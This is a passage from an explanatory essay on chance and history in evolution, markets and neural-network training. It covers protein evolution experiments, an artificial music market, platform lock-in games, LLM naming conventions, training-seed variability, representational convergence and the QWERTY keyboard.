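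The researchers compared the sequences of 745 members of the wider family and inferred the probable sequences of their ancestors. They then made and tested the ancestral proteins. The common ancestor of MCL-1 and BCL-2, which existed before the last common ancestor of all animals, bound both partners, and the BCL-2 line later lost the ability to bind NOXA.

The researchers started with six proteins, four reconstructed ancestors and two human proteins. Three could bind both BID and NOXA, and the researchers selected these to keep binding BID and stop binding NOXA. The other three could bind only BID, and the researchers selected them to gain the ability to bind NOXA. Each protein had four separate runs, for a total of 24. The researchers put the gene for the protein in a virus that infects bacteria. The virus could produce infectious offspring only if its protein bound the right partner, and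 binding the wrong one made most of the offspring defective. Each run lasted four days, or about 100 rounds of viral reproduction.

All 24 runs produced proteins with the required binding, but their sequences had little in common. In total, 100 new amino-acid states (a particular amino acid at a particular position) reached a frequency above 5% in at least one run. Of these, 73 appeared in a single run, and only four appeared in more than one run from more than one starting protein. One mutation occurred in every run that selected for losing the ability to bind NOXA, but it had no detectable effect on binding.

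Two runs from the same protein differed, on average, in 78% of the states they had acquired, which shows how much chance mattered. Two runs from different proteins under the same selection differed in 92%, and the increase shows the additional effect of history.

Xie and colleagues also measured genetic variation as the probability that two randomly chosen copies of the gene differ at a variable site. Let $V_r$ be the variation within one run, $V_g$ the variation among runs from one starting protein, and $V_t$ the variation among runs from different starting proteins. Then

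$$\frac{V_t}{V_r} = \frac{V_g}{V_r} \times \frac{V_t}{V_g}.$$

The first ratio on the right, which measures chance, averaged about 1.3, and the second, which measures history, averaged about 1.8. Together they multiplied the variation by about 2.4. The effect of history grew with the evolutionary distance between the starting proteins, while the effect of chance stayed roughly the same. For proteins as far apart as human MCL-1 and human BCL-2, history roughly doubled the variation, an increase about three times as large as that from chance.

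The experiments did not repeat what happened in nature either. None of the runs that lost NOXA binding acquired any of the changes that occurred during the period when the BCL-2 lineage lost it. In the runs that regained binding, only two of those changes reversed, both in runs that started from the ancestor just after the loss.

The success of all 24 runs is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because a lineage could not survive for long without binding. The researchers also described function (whether a protein bound two partners) in much less detail than sequence. The comparison between 78% and 92% avoids this mismatch because both figures use the same description.

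### Why the same mutation stops working

Mutations often have different effects in different proteins because of epistasis, which means that the effect of a mutation depends on which others are present. If $f_0$ is some property of the original protein, $f_a$ and $f_b$ are its values with either of two mutations, and $f_{ab}$ is its value with both, then the epistasis between them is

$$\epsilon = f_{ab} - f_a - f_b + f_0.$$

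$\epsilon$ is zero when the two effects add up. The effects of mutations did not add up in the four runs in which human MCL-1 lost NOXA binding. All four acquired a mutation called v189G, but it greatly reduced NOXA binding only when other mutations accompanied it, and those others did not reduce binding by themselves. In idealized numbers, if NOXA binding is 100 in the original, 100 with either change alone and 0 with both, then $\epsilon = 0 - 100 - 100 + 100 = -100$. The accompanying mutations varied from run to run because several sets could produce this effect, and chance determined which one arose.

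To see whether epistasis also explained the effect of history, Xie and colleagues transferred the mutations that had changed binding in one starting protein into the others. Eleven of the twelve transfers failed because the mutations either damaged binding to BID or did not produce the required change in NOXA binding. The only success was between the two most similar proteins, from a later ancestor into an earlier one, and the reverse transfer failed.

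The routes by which evolution could reach a given function therefore kept changing, even while the function stayed the same. Proteins that now have the same function can also differ in what they can evolve next. When the researchers selected for proteins that bind NOXA but not BID, a combination that never arose in nature, human MCL-1 evolved it readily. Two descendants of human BCL-2 had already evolved the same binding as MCL-1 in the earlier runs, yet both died out under the new selection. Both could still evolve to bind BID but not NOXA, so they had not lost the ability to evolve altogether.

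These results support Beatty's point that chance can produce constraint. Chance is needed for lineages with the same ancestor and environment to diverge, and epistasis is needed for their differences to affect which mutations work later. The citrate-eating bacteria had shown the same combination of chance and epistasis in a single population.

Some outcomes are predictable despite epistasis. In another test, the researchers selected human BCL-2 only for keeping its ability to bind BID, then looked for variants that had gained NOXA binding by accident. They sequenced twelve, and eleven had the same mutation, r165L, which was also common when they selected for NOXA binding directly. The same mutation recurred because human BCL-2 had few ways to gain the function.

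These results come from one protein family under unusual conditions. The virus populations were very large, selection was strong, and mutation was fast and aimed at a single gene. These conditions should make evolution more repeatable, so chance may have mattered more in nature. On the other hand, an animal cell contains many other molecules that the protein must bind or avoid, which could have left fewer workable sequences.

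### Where the pattern holds and where it fails

The experiments so far suggest that functions under strong selection usually converge, but the genes and sequences behind them still reflect their lineage's history, and increasingly so as lineages diverge. Recent studies of other organisms support parts of this, but each part has exceptions.

Budding yeast and fission yeast are a good test of deep divergence. They share about 4,500 of their roughly 6,000 genes, but their lineages separated so long ago that those genes no longer sit in the same order. Each adapted repeatably to the same broth, mostly through different genes, as the pattern predicts. N’Guessan and colleagues report that their fitness did not converge, because budding yeast started out much fitter and then gained more over 10,000 generations. They suggest that budding yeast had an inherited advantage because it ferments sugar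 well and can survive without its mitochondrial DNA, which helps in a sealed, unshaken dish with little oxygen. Fission yeast ferments poorly under such conditions and dies without that DNA.

Fruit flies provide the best counterexample to the claim that a population's genes retain traces of its history. In *Beyond fixation* (2026), Arnold, Greenspan and colleagues used flies descended from one wild stock. Some populations had reproduced on a 10-day cycle for hundreds of generations, and others on a 28-day cycle. Flies on the shorter cycle developed faster and died younger. The researchers then switched ten populations from each cycle to the other. After about 50 to 180 generations, depending on the direction and the trait, the flies' development times and death rates matched those of populations that had long lived on the same cycle. Their genes matched too, with no significant difference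 at any of the nearly 1.4 million variable sites in the genome.

This comparison counted a site only if the frequency of a variant differed by at least 0.3, so many smaller differences could remain. The convergence is still striking, probably because the flies did not have to wait for new mutations. They reproduce sexually, and although a long separation had changed how common gene variants were, the populations still carried many of the same ones from their common ancestors. Some variants that seemed to have disappeared were still present at very low frequencies. Arnold and colleagues think selection had preserved them, because variants that help a fly early in life can harm it later.

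The traits of seed beetles from California, Brazil and Yemen evolved more repeatably in heat, where selection was stronger, than in cold. In *Repeatability of evolution and genomic predictions of temperature adaptation in seed beetles*, Rêgo, Baur and colleagues (2025) kept beetles from each region at either 23°C or 35°C, six degrees below or above their usual temperature, with two populations for each combination of region and temperature. They represented each population's changes in seven traits, such as adult weight and number of offspring, as a direction in seven-dimensional space. The angle between two populations' directions is 0 degrees if they evolved in exactly the same way and 90 if their changes are unrelated. The average angle was 39 degrees in the heat and 67 in the cold.

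Selection, however, seems to have acted on 296 genes in all six cold populations but on only 51 in all six hot ones. Both figures are far above what chance would produce. Genetic data could predict how well a heated population had adapted only when the data came from beetles of the same region. Rêgo and colleagues suspect that there are many genetic ways to cope with heat and that epistasis matters more under heat. If so, strong selection can make traits more predictable while making the underlying genetic changes less predictable.

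Populations can evolve in parallel without converging. The hot populations changed in more parallel ways than the cold ones, but their traits ended up further apart on average than they had begun, while those of the cold populations moved closer together. The bacteria on maltose did converge, because the clones that started behind improved more than the others.

A small difference in history can also matter as much as a large one. Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025), in *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment*, compared ordinary *E. coli* with a strain that lacked one gene, *fimA*, which the cells need to make the fibres that bind them into a film. In well-shaken flasks, where a film is useless, both strains evolved similarly. In tubes, the ordinary bacteria formed films and colonized both the surface, where there is more oxygen, and the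 liquid below. After 215 generations, the populations without *fimA* in tubes were only about 4% fitter than their ancestor, while the other three groups had gained 29 to 40%.

Those figures probably exaggerate the gap, because each compares a population with its own ancestor, and the strain without *fimA* started out fitter. The ordinary bacteria from the tubes ended up barely detectably fitter than that strain's ancestor ($p = 0.047$), so it is unclear how far apart the two groups were at the end. But lacking the gene clearly affected which parts of the tube the bacteria could use, and none of the populations without it evolved another way to form a film.

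Blount and colleagues describe a similar case in which two closely related viruses differed sharply in how much further they could adapt. In their survey of 14 historical-difference experiments, convergence tended to weaken as lineages spent longer apart, especially if they had lived in different environments. But the flies and the *fimA* strain suggest that time apart is only a rough guide. The flies had been on different cycles for hundreds of generations and kept nearly everything they needed to change back, while the bacteria differed by one gene that happened to be important in a tube. Smith, Smith and colleagues found in *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* that both distant and recent history affected the fitness of bacterial populations, but only recent history did so predictably. A biologist who knows that two lineages separated long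 ago may therefore have good reason to expect them to adapt differently but be unable to predict how.

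## Experiments that rerun a market or a convention

An experimenter can, in effect, replay a small piece of social history in parallel by randomly dividing a large crowd into groups, giving each group the same choices, and seeing whether they reach the same outcome. Random assignment makes the groups alike for practical purposes, although people can't be copied as Lenski copied bacteria.

### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

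Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download any they liked. Most visitors were American teenagers and young adults. They ran two experiments on the site, with 14,341 participants in all. In each experiment, a fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds" of about 700 people, who could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. The first experiment showed the songs in a grid, in random order. The second listed them in a column with the most downloaded at the top, so that popularity was harder to ignore.

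In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts, and they were more unequal in the second experiment than in the first. The worlds also disagreed about which songs were hits. If $m_{ij}$ is song $i$'s share of the downloads in world $j$, then the measure of unpredictability is

$$U = \frac{1}{48}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k}\left|m_{ij}-m_{ik}\right|,$$

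which is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds, over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs.

Chance alone would make the worlds differ somewhat. A world in the first experiment recorded about 830 downloads, or 17 per song, and an average song could easily get 13 in one world and 21 in another even if no one copied anyone. Salganik and colleagues therefore split the group that saw no download counts into random halves, each about the size of a world, and repeated this 1,000 times. The worlds differed from one another significantly more than the halves did. Showing the songs in order of popularity made the outcomes even less predictable.

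They measured a song's quality, meaning its appeal to this crowd, by its popularity in the group that saw no download counts. Better songs did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible, and the ranks of the middling songs varied most. Quality probably mattered a little more than these results suggest, because the first experiment measured it from only about 33 downloads per song.

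Anyone who saw only one of these worlds would have found a clear set of hits and could have explained them by the audience's taste. Salganik and colleagues make this point about experts in general. The more people know about one another's choices, the more they seem to agree, so success looks predictable afterwards even though other songs would have succeeded in another world.

### Turning the chart upside down

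The songs started level in all eight worlds, so those worlds don't show whether a weak song could keep an unearned lead. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested this in a further experiment with 12,207 participants. They let visitors establish a real ranking and then inverted it, so that the most popular song displayed the count of the least popular, and so on through the list. New visitors then added their own downloads to the false counts. The experimenters therefore knew exactly what had been changed in this replay.

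For most songs, the false popularity became real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the inversion did not last across the whole chart. Visitors also downloaded fewer songs, perhaps because the chart led them to songs they didn't much like.

In *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt describes how such a recovery can work. Some people resist the popular choice and take the better one, which gives others a reason to do the same. Suppose that two songs compete, that 20% of visitors pick the better song whatever the counts, and that each of the rest copies one earlier visitor at random. If the worse song has a share $y$ of all choices so far, it gets the next one with probability $0.8y$. This is less than $y$, so its share eventually shrinks toward zero. But the share falls slowly, in proportion to $n^{-0.2}$ after $n$ choices, so halving it takes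 $2^5 = 32$ times as many choices. If the worse song starts with 100 false downloads and its rival with none, the two are level after about 3,200 choices. If 50% of visitors chose on merit, it would take about 400.

A false start can therefore be certain to fade and still outlast the product. (If people copy majorities instead of individuals, it may never fade, as in some of the nonlinear urns.)

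### The search for QWERTY in the laboratory

The QWERTY keyboard is the economists' usual example of a market stuck with an inferior product, though they dispute whether it is inferior. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, tried to create such a market. Eighty participants played in groups of four, with two people of each type, like buyers and sellers. They chose between two platforms that worked like rival marketplaces. Participants earned more on a platform if more people of the other type used it, and less if the other person of their own type did. For the first five periods only one platform was open, usually the worse one. Then the second opened, and participants chose between the two in each of the next ten periods.

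All 60 of these markets settled on a single platform, and it was never the worse one. When the better platform arrived second and charged a higher fee, it gained market share more slowly but still reached 90% after four periods, according to a summary by Hossain's university, HKUST (2010). Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of QWERTY outcomes is more in theorists' minds than in real markets. The economist Peter Klein agreed in a blog post, *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (2009), that such effects have no economic significance.

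The result does count against the idea that lock-in happens simply because people expect everyone else to stay with a bad standard. In one version of the experiment, each player earned 7 points per period, after fees, if all four were on the worse platform, and 9 if all four were on the better one. A player who moved to the better platform alone earned 1. Anyone who expected the others to stay therefore had good reason to stay too, but the groups always left the worse platform.

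Escaping was easier than it sounds, though. *Platform Selection in the Lab* (Heggedal and Helland, 2014) reprints the payoffs. Two players of opposite types who moved together would still earn 7 each even if the other two stayed behind, so a player needed only one partner to move without loss. A player who moved alone lost 6 points for a period but stood to gain 2 in every later period if the others followed.

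The economist Tom Bozzo (2009) objected that the experiment leaves out what makes lock-in possible in Arthur's model, because the benefits of adoption don't accumulate and people don't arrive in a random order. He is right, and the omission matters a great deal. After five periods of monopoly, the older platform had gained no improvements or stock of past users, and only the players' memories carried over. But he also wrongly accepts that the game has a single equilibrium. Heggedal and Helland list three outcomes in which no player gains by switching alone, plus a fourth in which players choose at random. In one of the three, everyone uses the worse platform.

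Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment with Norwegian students and got the same result. They then greatly raised one number in each payoff table, the amount a player earned on the worse platform when both players of the other type were there but the rival of the player's own type was not. Such a player was like a lone seller with two buyers. In one version this payoff rose from 13 to 24 points before fees. Nobody could expect to keep it for long, because the absent rival would do better by coming back, so standard theory predicts that the change should make no difference. But the better platform's share in the last ten periods fell from over 80% to under 30%.

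The groups did not settle on the worse platform, so this was not a QWERTY outcome either. In the final set of periods, 27% of players switched from one period to the next, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland think players were repeating choices that had paid well earlier.

They also found that a head start mattered. In the final set, under the changed payoffs, the better platform's share averaged 51% in groups where it had opened first and 24% where it had opened second. Under the original payoffs, it averaged 99% and 93%. Each average comes from only four or five groups, and both differences are barely significant, but they suggest that opening second can leave the better platform with a smaller share even in a market that mostly corrects for a late start.

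*Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011), a follow-up to the first experiment, again found that markets tip to the more efficient platform when the platforms differ mainly in quality. But Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* (2012) reports that players converged on one platform even when the two were identical, so something other than quality must have determined which platform won in that case.

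### Language models that agree on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied choices between options of equal quality, using agents that ran on large language models. Each population had 24 agents running the same model. At every step, the researchers paired two agents at random and had each pick one of the same ten letters as a "name". Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's instructions included the results of its last five meetings but did not mention that it belonged to a larger group. The researchers shuffled the list of letters each time so that no letter could benefit from its position.

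With all four models tested, whole populations ended up using one name, in most cases within 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agents did so too. A convention therefore formed reliably, but the winning name varied between runs. Some names won much more often than others, and the favourites depended on the model.

A plain preference explains part of this. When agents could pick any letter of the alphabet, they overwhelmingly began with A, and the population always settled on A. But some names were also favourites in populations whose agents had shown no measurable preference at the start. Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened in Meta's Llama 3.1 when the only names were Q and M:

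| Earlier meetings in memory | Chance of choosing M |
|---|---|
| None | 50.8% |
| One | 48.7% |
| Two | 56.3% |

The first two figures are statistically indistinguishable from even odds. After one meeting, agents nearly always repeated a name that had matched and dropped one that hadn't. The asymmetry appeared after two meetings, most clearly when both had failed. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. M therefore became slightly more common, which made it more likely to match and so more common still. Arthur's market amplifies small differences in taste in much the same way.

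Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias and say that testing isolated agents would not easily reveal it, which is true of agents with empty memories. But the figures in the table come from giving a single agent particular memories, so the bias belongs to the individual model, and a tester who knew which memories to try could find it without running a population.

The researchers then tried to overturn a convention. They started with populations in which every agent remembered only one name, and added a group of committed agents that always used the other. Everyone switched if the committed group exceeded a critical size, while a smaller group only kept the population mixed. Overturning the favoured name took a larger group than overturning the other one. The required share of committed agents ranged from 2% in one model (presumably a single agent, since that population had 48) to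 a majority of 67% in another. Llama 3.1 populations that began on the disfavoured name abandoned it even without committed agents. In a comparable experiment with people, which Ashery and colleagues cite, the threshold was about 25%.

The extremes are not strictly comparable, because the agents in the 2% case remembered only three meetings and could forget the old convention sooner. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well favour different conventions and have different thresholds.

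### What made early leads last

| | Music market | Platform game | Naming game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of switching | Did not arise, since each person took part once | At most a few points in one period | A penalty for each mismatch |
| View of others' choices | Running totals for the whole world | Mostly deducible from one's own earnings | The last few partners |
| Quality gap | Large for some songs, but unknown until people listened | 9 points against 7 or 8, known in advance | None |
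| Result | Different hits in different worlds | The better platform won | One name won, usually a favourite |

Conditions in the platform game strongly favored the better platform. Players knew which platform was better and by how much, and they could correct a mistake in the next period. Visitors to the music site had to spend time on a song to find out whether they liked it, so the counts influenced which songs they played. This may be why a false ranking lasted for most songs but not for the best ones, which needed only a few listeners to start recovering. When the options are equally good, as in the naming game, even a bias too small to detect at the start can decide which one wins.

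In many technology markets, as on the music site, buyers arrive one at a time, see what is popular, and can't judge a product well until they have used it. As in the other two experiments, they often also benefit from making the same choice as other people. But none of the three experiments includes the costs of retraining staff, replacing machines or converting old files, which make a real standard harder to leave than a laboratory platform. Finding one partner willing to switch also isn't enough to move a market of millions to another standard.

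Other omissions work in the opposite direction. Players in the Norwegian laboratory were not allowed to talk, whereas real customers can agree to switch together, and a company with a better product can advertise it or pay people to try it. Switching costs also fall when buyers have to replace their equipment anyway. A technology market comes closest to the platform game at such moments. If an inferior product keeps its lead then, that is much better evidence of lock-in than if it keeps its lead while the old equipment still works.

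## Rerunning the training of neural networks

A programmer can copy a neural network exactly and train it again as often as the budget allows, which is impossible with a group of people. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a sentence into an output such as a prediction of the next word. Training usually starts from random weights. The program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures its error (the loss), adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and moves on to the next batch.

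The initial weights and the order of the examples are random. As in Avida, the computer generates both from a starting number, here called the seed, although the hardware can add some randomness. A replay with a new seed changes only the initial weights and the order of the examples. Everything else, including the network's design, the data and the training settings, makes up the recipe and stays the same.

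### One changed weight

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) ran altered replays of this kind. They trained a small image-recognition network to a chosen point, made two copies, changed one slightly, and trained both on the same examples in the same order. To compare the finished networks, they moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measured how much the loss rose along the way. A large rise means the two networks have reached separate solutions.

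Changing a single weight at the very start of training was enough to make two copies of a network reach different solutions. Such small changes had considerably less effect by 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large changes, about a tenth of the size of the initial weights, had any effect. Which solution a network reaches is therefore fragile at first but soon becomes robust. Its performance is much less fragile, since both copies learned to do the task about equally well.

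*Pre-training under infinite compute* points the same way for language models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares three sets of five runs. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. If the two sources added up independently, they would give about 0.0105 together. Instead, either one alone produces nearly the whole spread, as one would expect if almost any early difference can send training somewhere else. (Five runs give only a rough estimate of a spread.)

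### Fifty runs of Pythia

The largest public set of reruns of this kind uses Pythia, a family of open language models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs to five existing ones, making ten runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size mostly reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests and went through the same stages of learning at about the same times. But in two of the ten runs at the largest size, the loss spiked during training and the final scores were worse.

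Individual answers were less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often two models give the same answer and $p_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. It settled at about 0.5. If a test has four options and the models use them equally often, that means the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Some of the disagreement is probably guesswork, because models this small can't answer many of the questions. Still, the number of correct answers was much more repeatable than the answers themselves, like the number of heads in a long run of coin tosses.

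Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, trained models of each size from five random seeds and compared the probabilities they gave to the next word. The models first became more alike, because they all began by learning how common each word is. When they started to use context, they diverged sharply, even though they were all getting better at prediction. The larger models then slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. The models agreed most on common words and grammatical ones such as "the". On rare words, they differed more after training than before.

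There are fewer reruns of larger models, but they suggest that a change to the training recipe can have a consistent effect even when a model's score is unpredictable. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on many tests varied greatly across eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights, even when the data order was fixed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares two recipes within each seed at 3 billion weights and finds that the change in recipe helped or hurt the same categories of task in all three seeds.

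### Abilities that only some runs acquire

An average across training runs can hide distinct groups of outcomes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The probability of landing in the successful cluster rose fairly smoothly with size, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size might see the ability appear suddenly, at a size that depended on the seed. Networks with a single layer never learned to add the longer numbers, whichever seed was used.

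Zhao and colleagues also took Qwen2.5, an existing language model, randomized its last layers 80 times, and each time continued training it on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the model had half a billion weights and questions made up 10% of the mix, some runs never learned to answer in the required format, while others scored at least as well as guessing. With 1.5 billion weights, all the runs learned the format. All the runs, at both sizes, kept most of a trained network, so they resemble Blount's restarts from late frozen samples more than a replay from the beginning.

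In another experiment, outcomes varied more among larger models. The researchers trained models from scratch to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. For a sentence like "The unicorn that can sing does move", only the first rule produces correct English. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70% on such sentences, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most of those with six layers scored 100% and some scored 0%, so the larger models were more systematic but did not all learn the same rule.

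Differences between seeds can also stay hidden until the task changes. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never gave them the cities' coordinates. All the runs ended with losses within a 5% band. They then trained the models to find the angle between two lines that join cities, using only groups of cities that were all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested them on mixed groups. Accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 runs reached 30%.

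The internal map that each model had formed seems to explain this. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to copy the map of one of the best, their accuracy rose to 28% and 27%, while copying that model's outputs instead left them at about 7%. The bacteria that started behind in Lenski's experiment had a similar hidden advantage. The cities are an artificial case, but a similar transfer between two Pythia models with 160 million weights raised accuracy on two-step questions from 26% to 40%.

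### Two ways to add on a clock

Networks can also get the same answers by different methods. The best-studied example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms that networks learn for it. Both begin by placing each number $a$ on a circle at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$.

In the clock algorithm, the network multiplies the coordinates of the two numbers to add their angles, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

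$$\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum. In the pizza algorithm, it averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and then doubles that point's angle. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out, the score becomes

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The correct sum still scores highest, but the scores are nearly equal when $a$ and $b$ lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then close to the centre. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of $w$.

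The random seed may explain little of this difference. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which standard network components compute easily, whereas the clock algorithm needs multiplication, so a network's design can favour one or the other. The models that learned different rules for forming questions are better evidence that chance alone can lead to different methods, because they shared the same design and training setup.

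Whether the two algorithms are different also depends on how abstractly they are described. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are both versions of the same, more abstract procedure. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the correct sum is the number common to all the sets. At that level of description the networks converge, although their scores follow different formulas.

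### Do capable models become alike?

Agreement between models with different designs, data and purposes would be better evidence of convergence than agreement between seeds. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that such models are converging on a shared statistical picture of reality. They compare the models' representations, the lists of numbers a network computes for each input. For each input, they find which other inputs have the closest representations in each of two models, then count how many of these the models have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more alike. Better language models also matched vision models more closely when the language models were given captions and the vision models the corresponding pictures.

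Huh and colleagues suggest that few representations can serve many tasks at once, that larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and that networks favour simple solutions. However, the match between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that they shared an average of 1.6 of the ten nearest neighbours of each input. This is more than the roughly 0.1 shared neighbours expected by chance, but far from complete agreement.

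Other measures compare all the distances between inputs at once. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that these measures can rise with the size of the networks even when their representations are unrelated. Wider networks produce more accidental similarity, and deeper ones have more layers to compare, which raises the score because researchers often report only the best-matching pair. Gröger and colleagues estimated the accidental part by shuffling which caption went with which picture. After they corrected for it, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on CKA, a standard global measure, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are close together, but not on how far apart things are.

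This correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the global trend may disappear because of how the correction treats the best-matching pair of layers, which would leave global convergence an open question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) extends the critique, suggesting that some of the reported alignment may be spurious correlation. This is a reasonable concern about the uncorrected global scores, but the agreement on neighbours remained after the shuffling.

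### Shared mistakes, shared ancestors

Models may resemble each other because of shared influences rather than convergence or chance. Different companies train their models on overlapping text from the internet and use similar designs, so the models, like animals that share *Pax6*, are not independent lineages. Huh and colleagues add that researchers share preferences, often want systems that work like people, and favour designs that suit the available chips.

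*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) tries to separate what models learn from what they start with. Language models with random weights scored 0.864 on CKA, and trained ones scored 0.612. The paper concludes that training makes models less alike and that the remaining similarity comes from shared design and data. Models can indeed score high without learning anything. But untrained networks may be alike because they barely change their inputs, in which case the similarity between trained models could still have arisen during training. CKA is also one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated.

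Models also make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 37 language models on more than 12,000 questions with ten options each. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. On one of these they all chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of them did. If they had picked wrong answers at random, only about 23% of them would have picked the most common one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them. More accurate models tended to share more errors.

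With ten possible answers, two models that are both right must agree, while two that are both wrong could have chosen different wrong answers from the nine available. Shared errors are therefore better evidence of common sources than of independent convergence, just as the same odd mistake in two exams suggests copying. Some shared errors may really be mistakes in the answer key. Good models would then agree on the right answer and be marked wrong, which could also help explain why accurate models share more errors.

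The comparison between vision and language models comes closest to using independent lineages, because vision models learn from pixels and language models from text. The measured agreement in this comparison is modest. The two lineages are still not fully independent, because people wrote the text about a world they had seen, and the same research community designed both kinds of model.

### What a new seed leaves unchanged

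All fifty Pythia runs used the same design and archive of English text. If another fifty seeds gave the same scores, that would be good evidence about the systems this recipe produces. It would not directly show whether researchers would have found the recipe if the field's history were rerun, because a new seed reruns only the training.

Kwok and colleagues found that training was more stable with larger batches and a longer period of small steps at the start. Engineers have good reason to keep settings that work reliably, so stability across seeds may also partly reflect their earlier trial and error.

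Instability across seeds also does not imply that the field's progress is fragile, because a laboratory that can afford many runs will train them and keep the best, even if only 15 in 278 turn out well.

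## The dispute over QWERTY, VHS and other cases of lock-in

Economists who think that small events locked in a real technology have to argue from a single history, because nobody can rerun the market. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) argued that early accidents had left typists with the wrong keyboard layout, QWERTY, and that ordinary competition had kept them on it.

This soon became an argument about whether markets choose well. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) says the theory behind the QWERTY story implies that the winning product will almost never be the best one. David didn't go that far, and wrote that his story could not establish how much of the world works this way. In Arthur's model, a better technology can still have better odds of winning.

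### How QWERTY became the standard

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, began working on his typewriter in the 1860s. Each key swung a metal typebar up from a circular basket to strike the underside of the paper. Neighbouring bars tended to jam if the typist hit their keys in quick succession, and the typist had to lift the carriage to see the damage. Sholes started with an alphabetical keyboard and had rearranged it into something close to QWERTY by 1873, when the arms maker Remington agreed to manufacture the machine.

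The QWERTY typewriter sold badly at first. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rivals then brought out typewriters that had no typebars to jam. Some of these used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row, DHIATENSOR, contains the letters needed to spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these typebar-free machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

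David attributes QWERTY's lock-in to touch typing, which spread from the late 1880s and whose pioneers had developed it on Remington's keyboard. A typewriter was more useful to an office that could hire people who knew its layout, and knowing a layout was more useful if many offices used it. David calls this technical interrelatedness. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the skill to another job.

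The second mechanism was economies of scale across the system of machines, typists and typing schools. Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines slightly more worth buying, and each machine bought made QWERTY slightly more worth learning. David models this as a nonlinear urn process in which typists with different tastes choose their training in random order. One layout was almost certain to take over, and the early choices determined which one it was.

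Finally, learning to type was a quasi-irreversible investment. By the 1890s a manufacturer could change its keyboard cheaply, but a trained typist could not easily change her habits, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. Switching had once been much easier. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) quotes a letter that Sholes's partner James Densmore typed on a new version of the keyboard in November 1872. By the end of the letter he was already getting "quite familiar with it". The platforms that players abandoned so quickly in the laboratory were also easy to leave, which makes them more like the keyboard of 1872 than that of 1895.

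### Was there a better keyboard?

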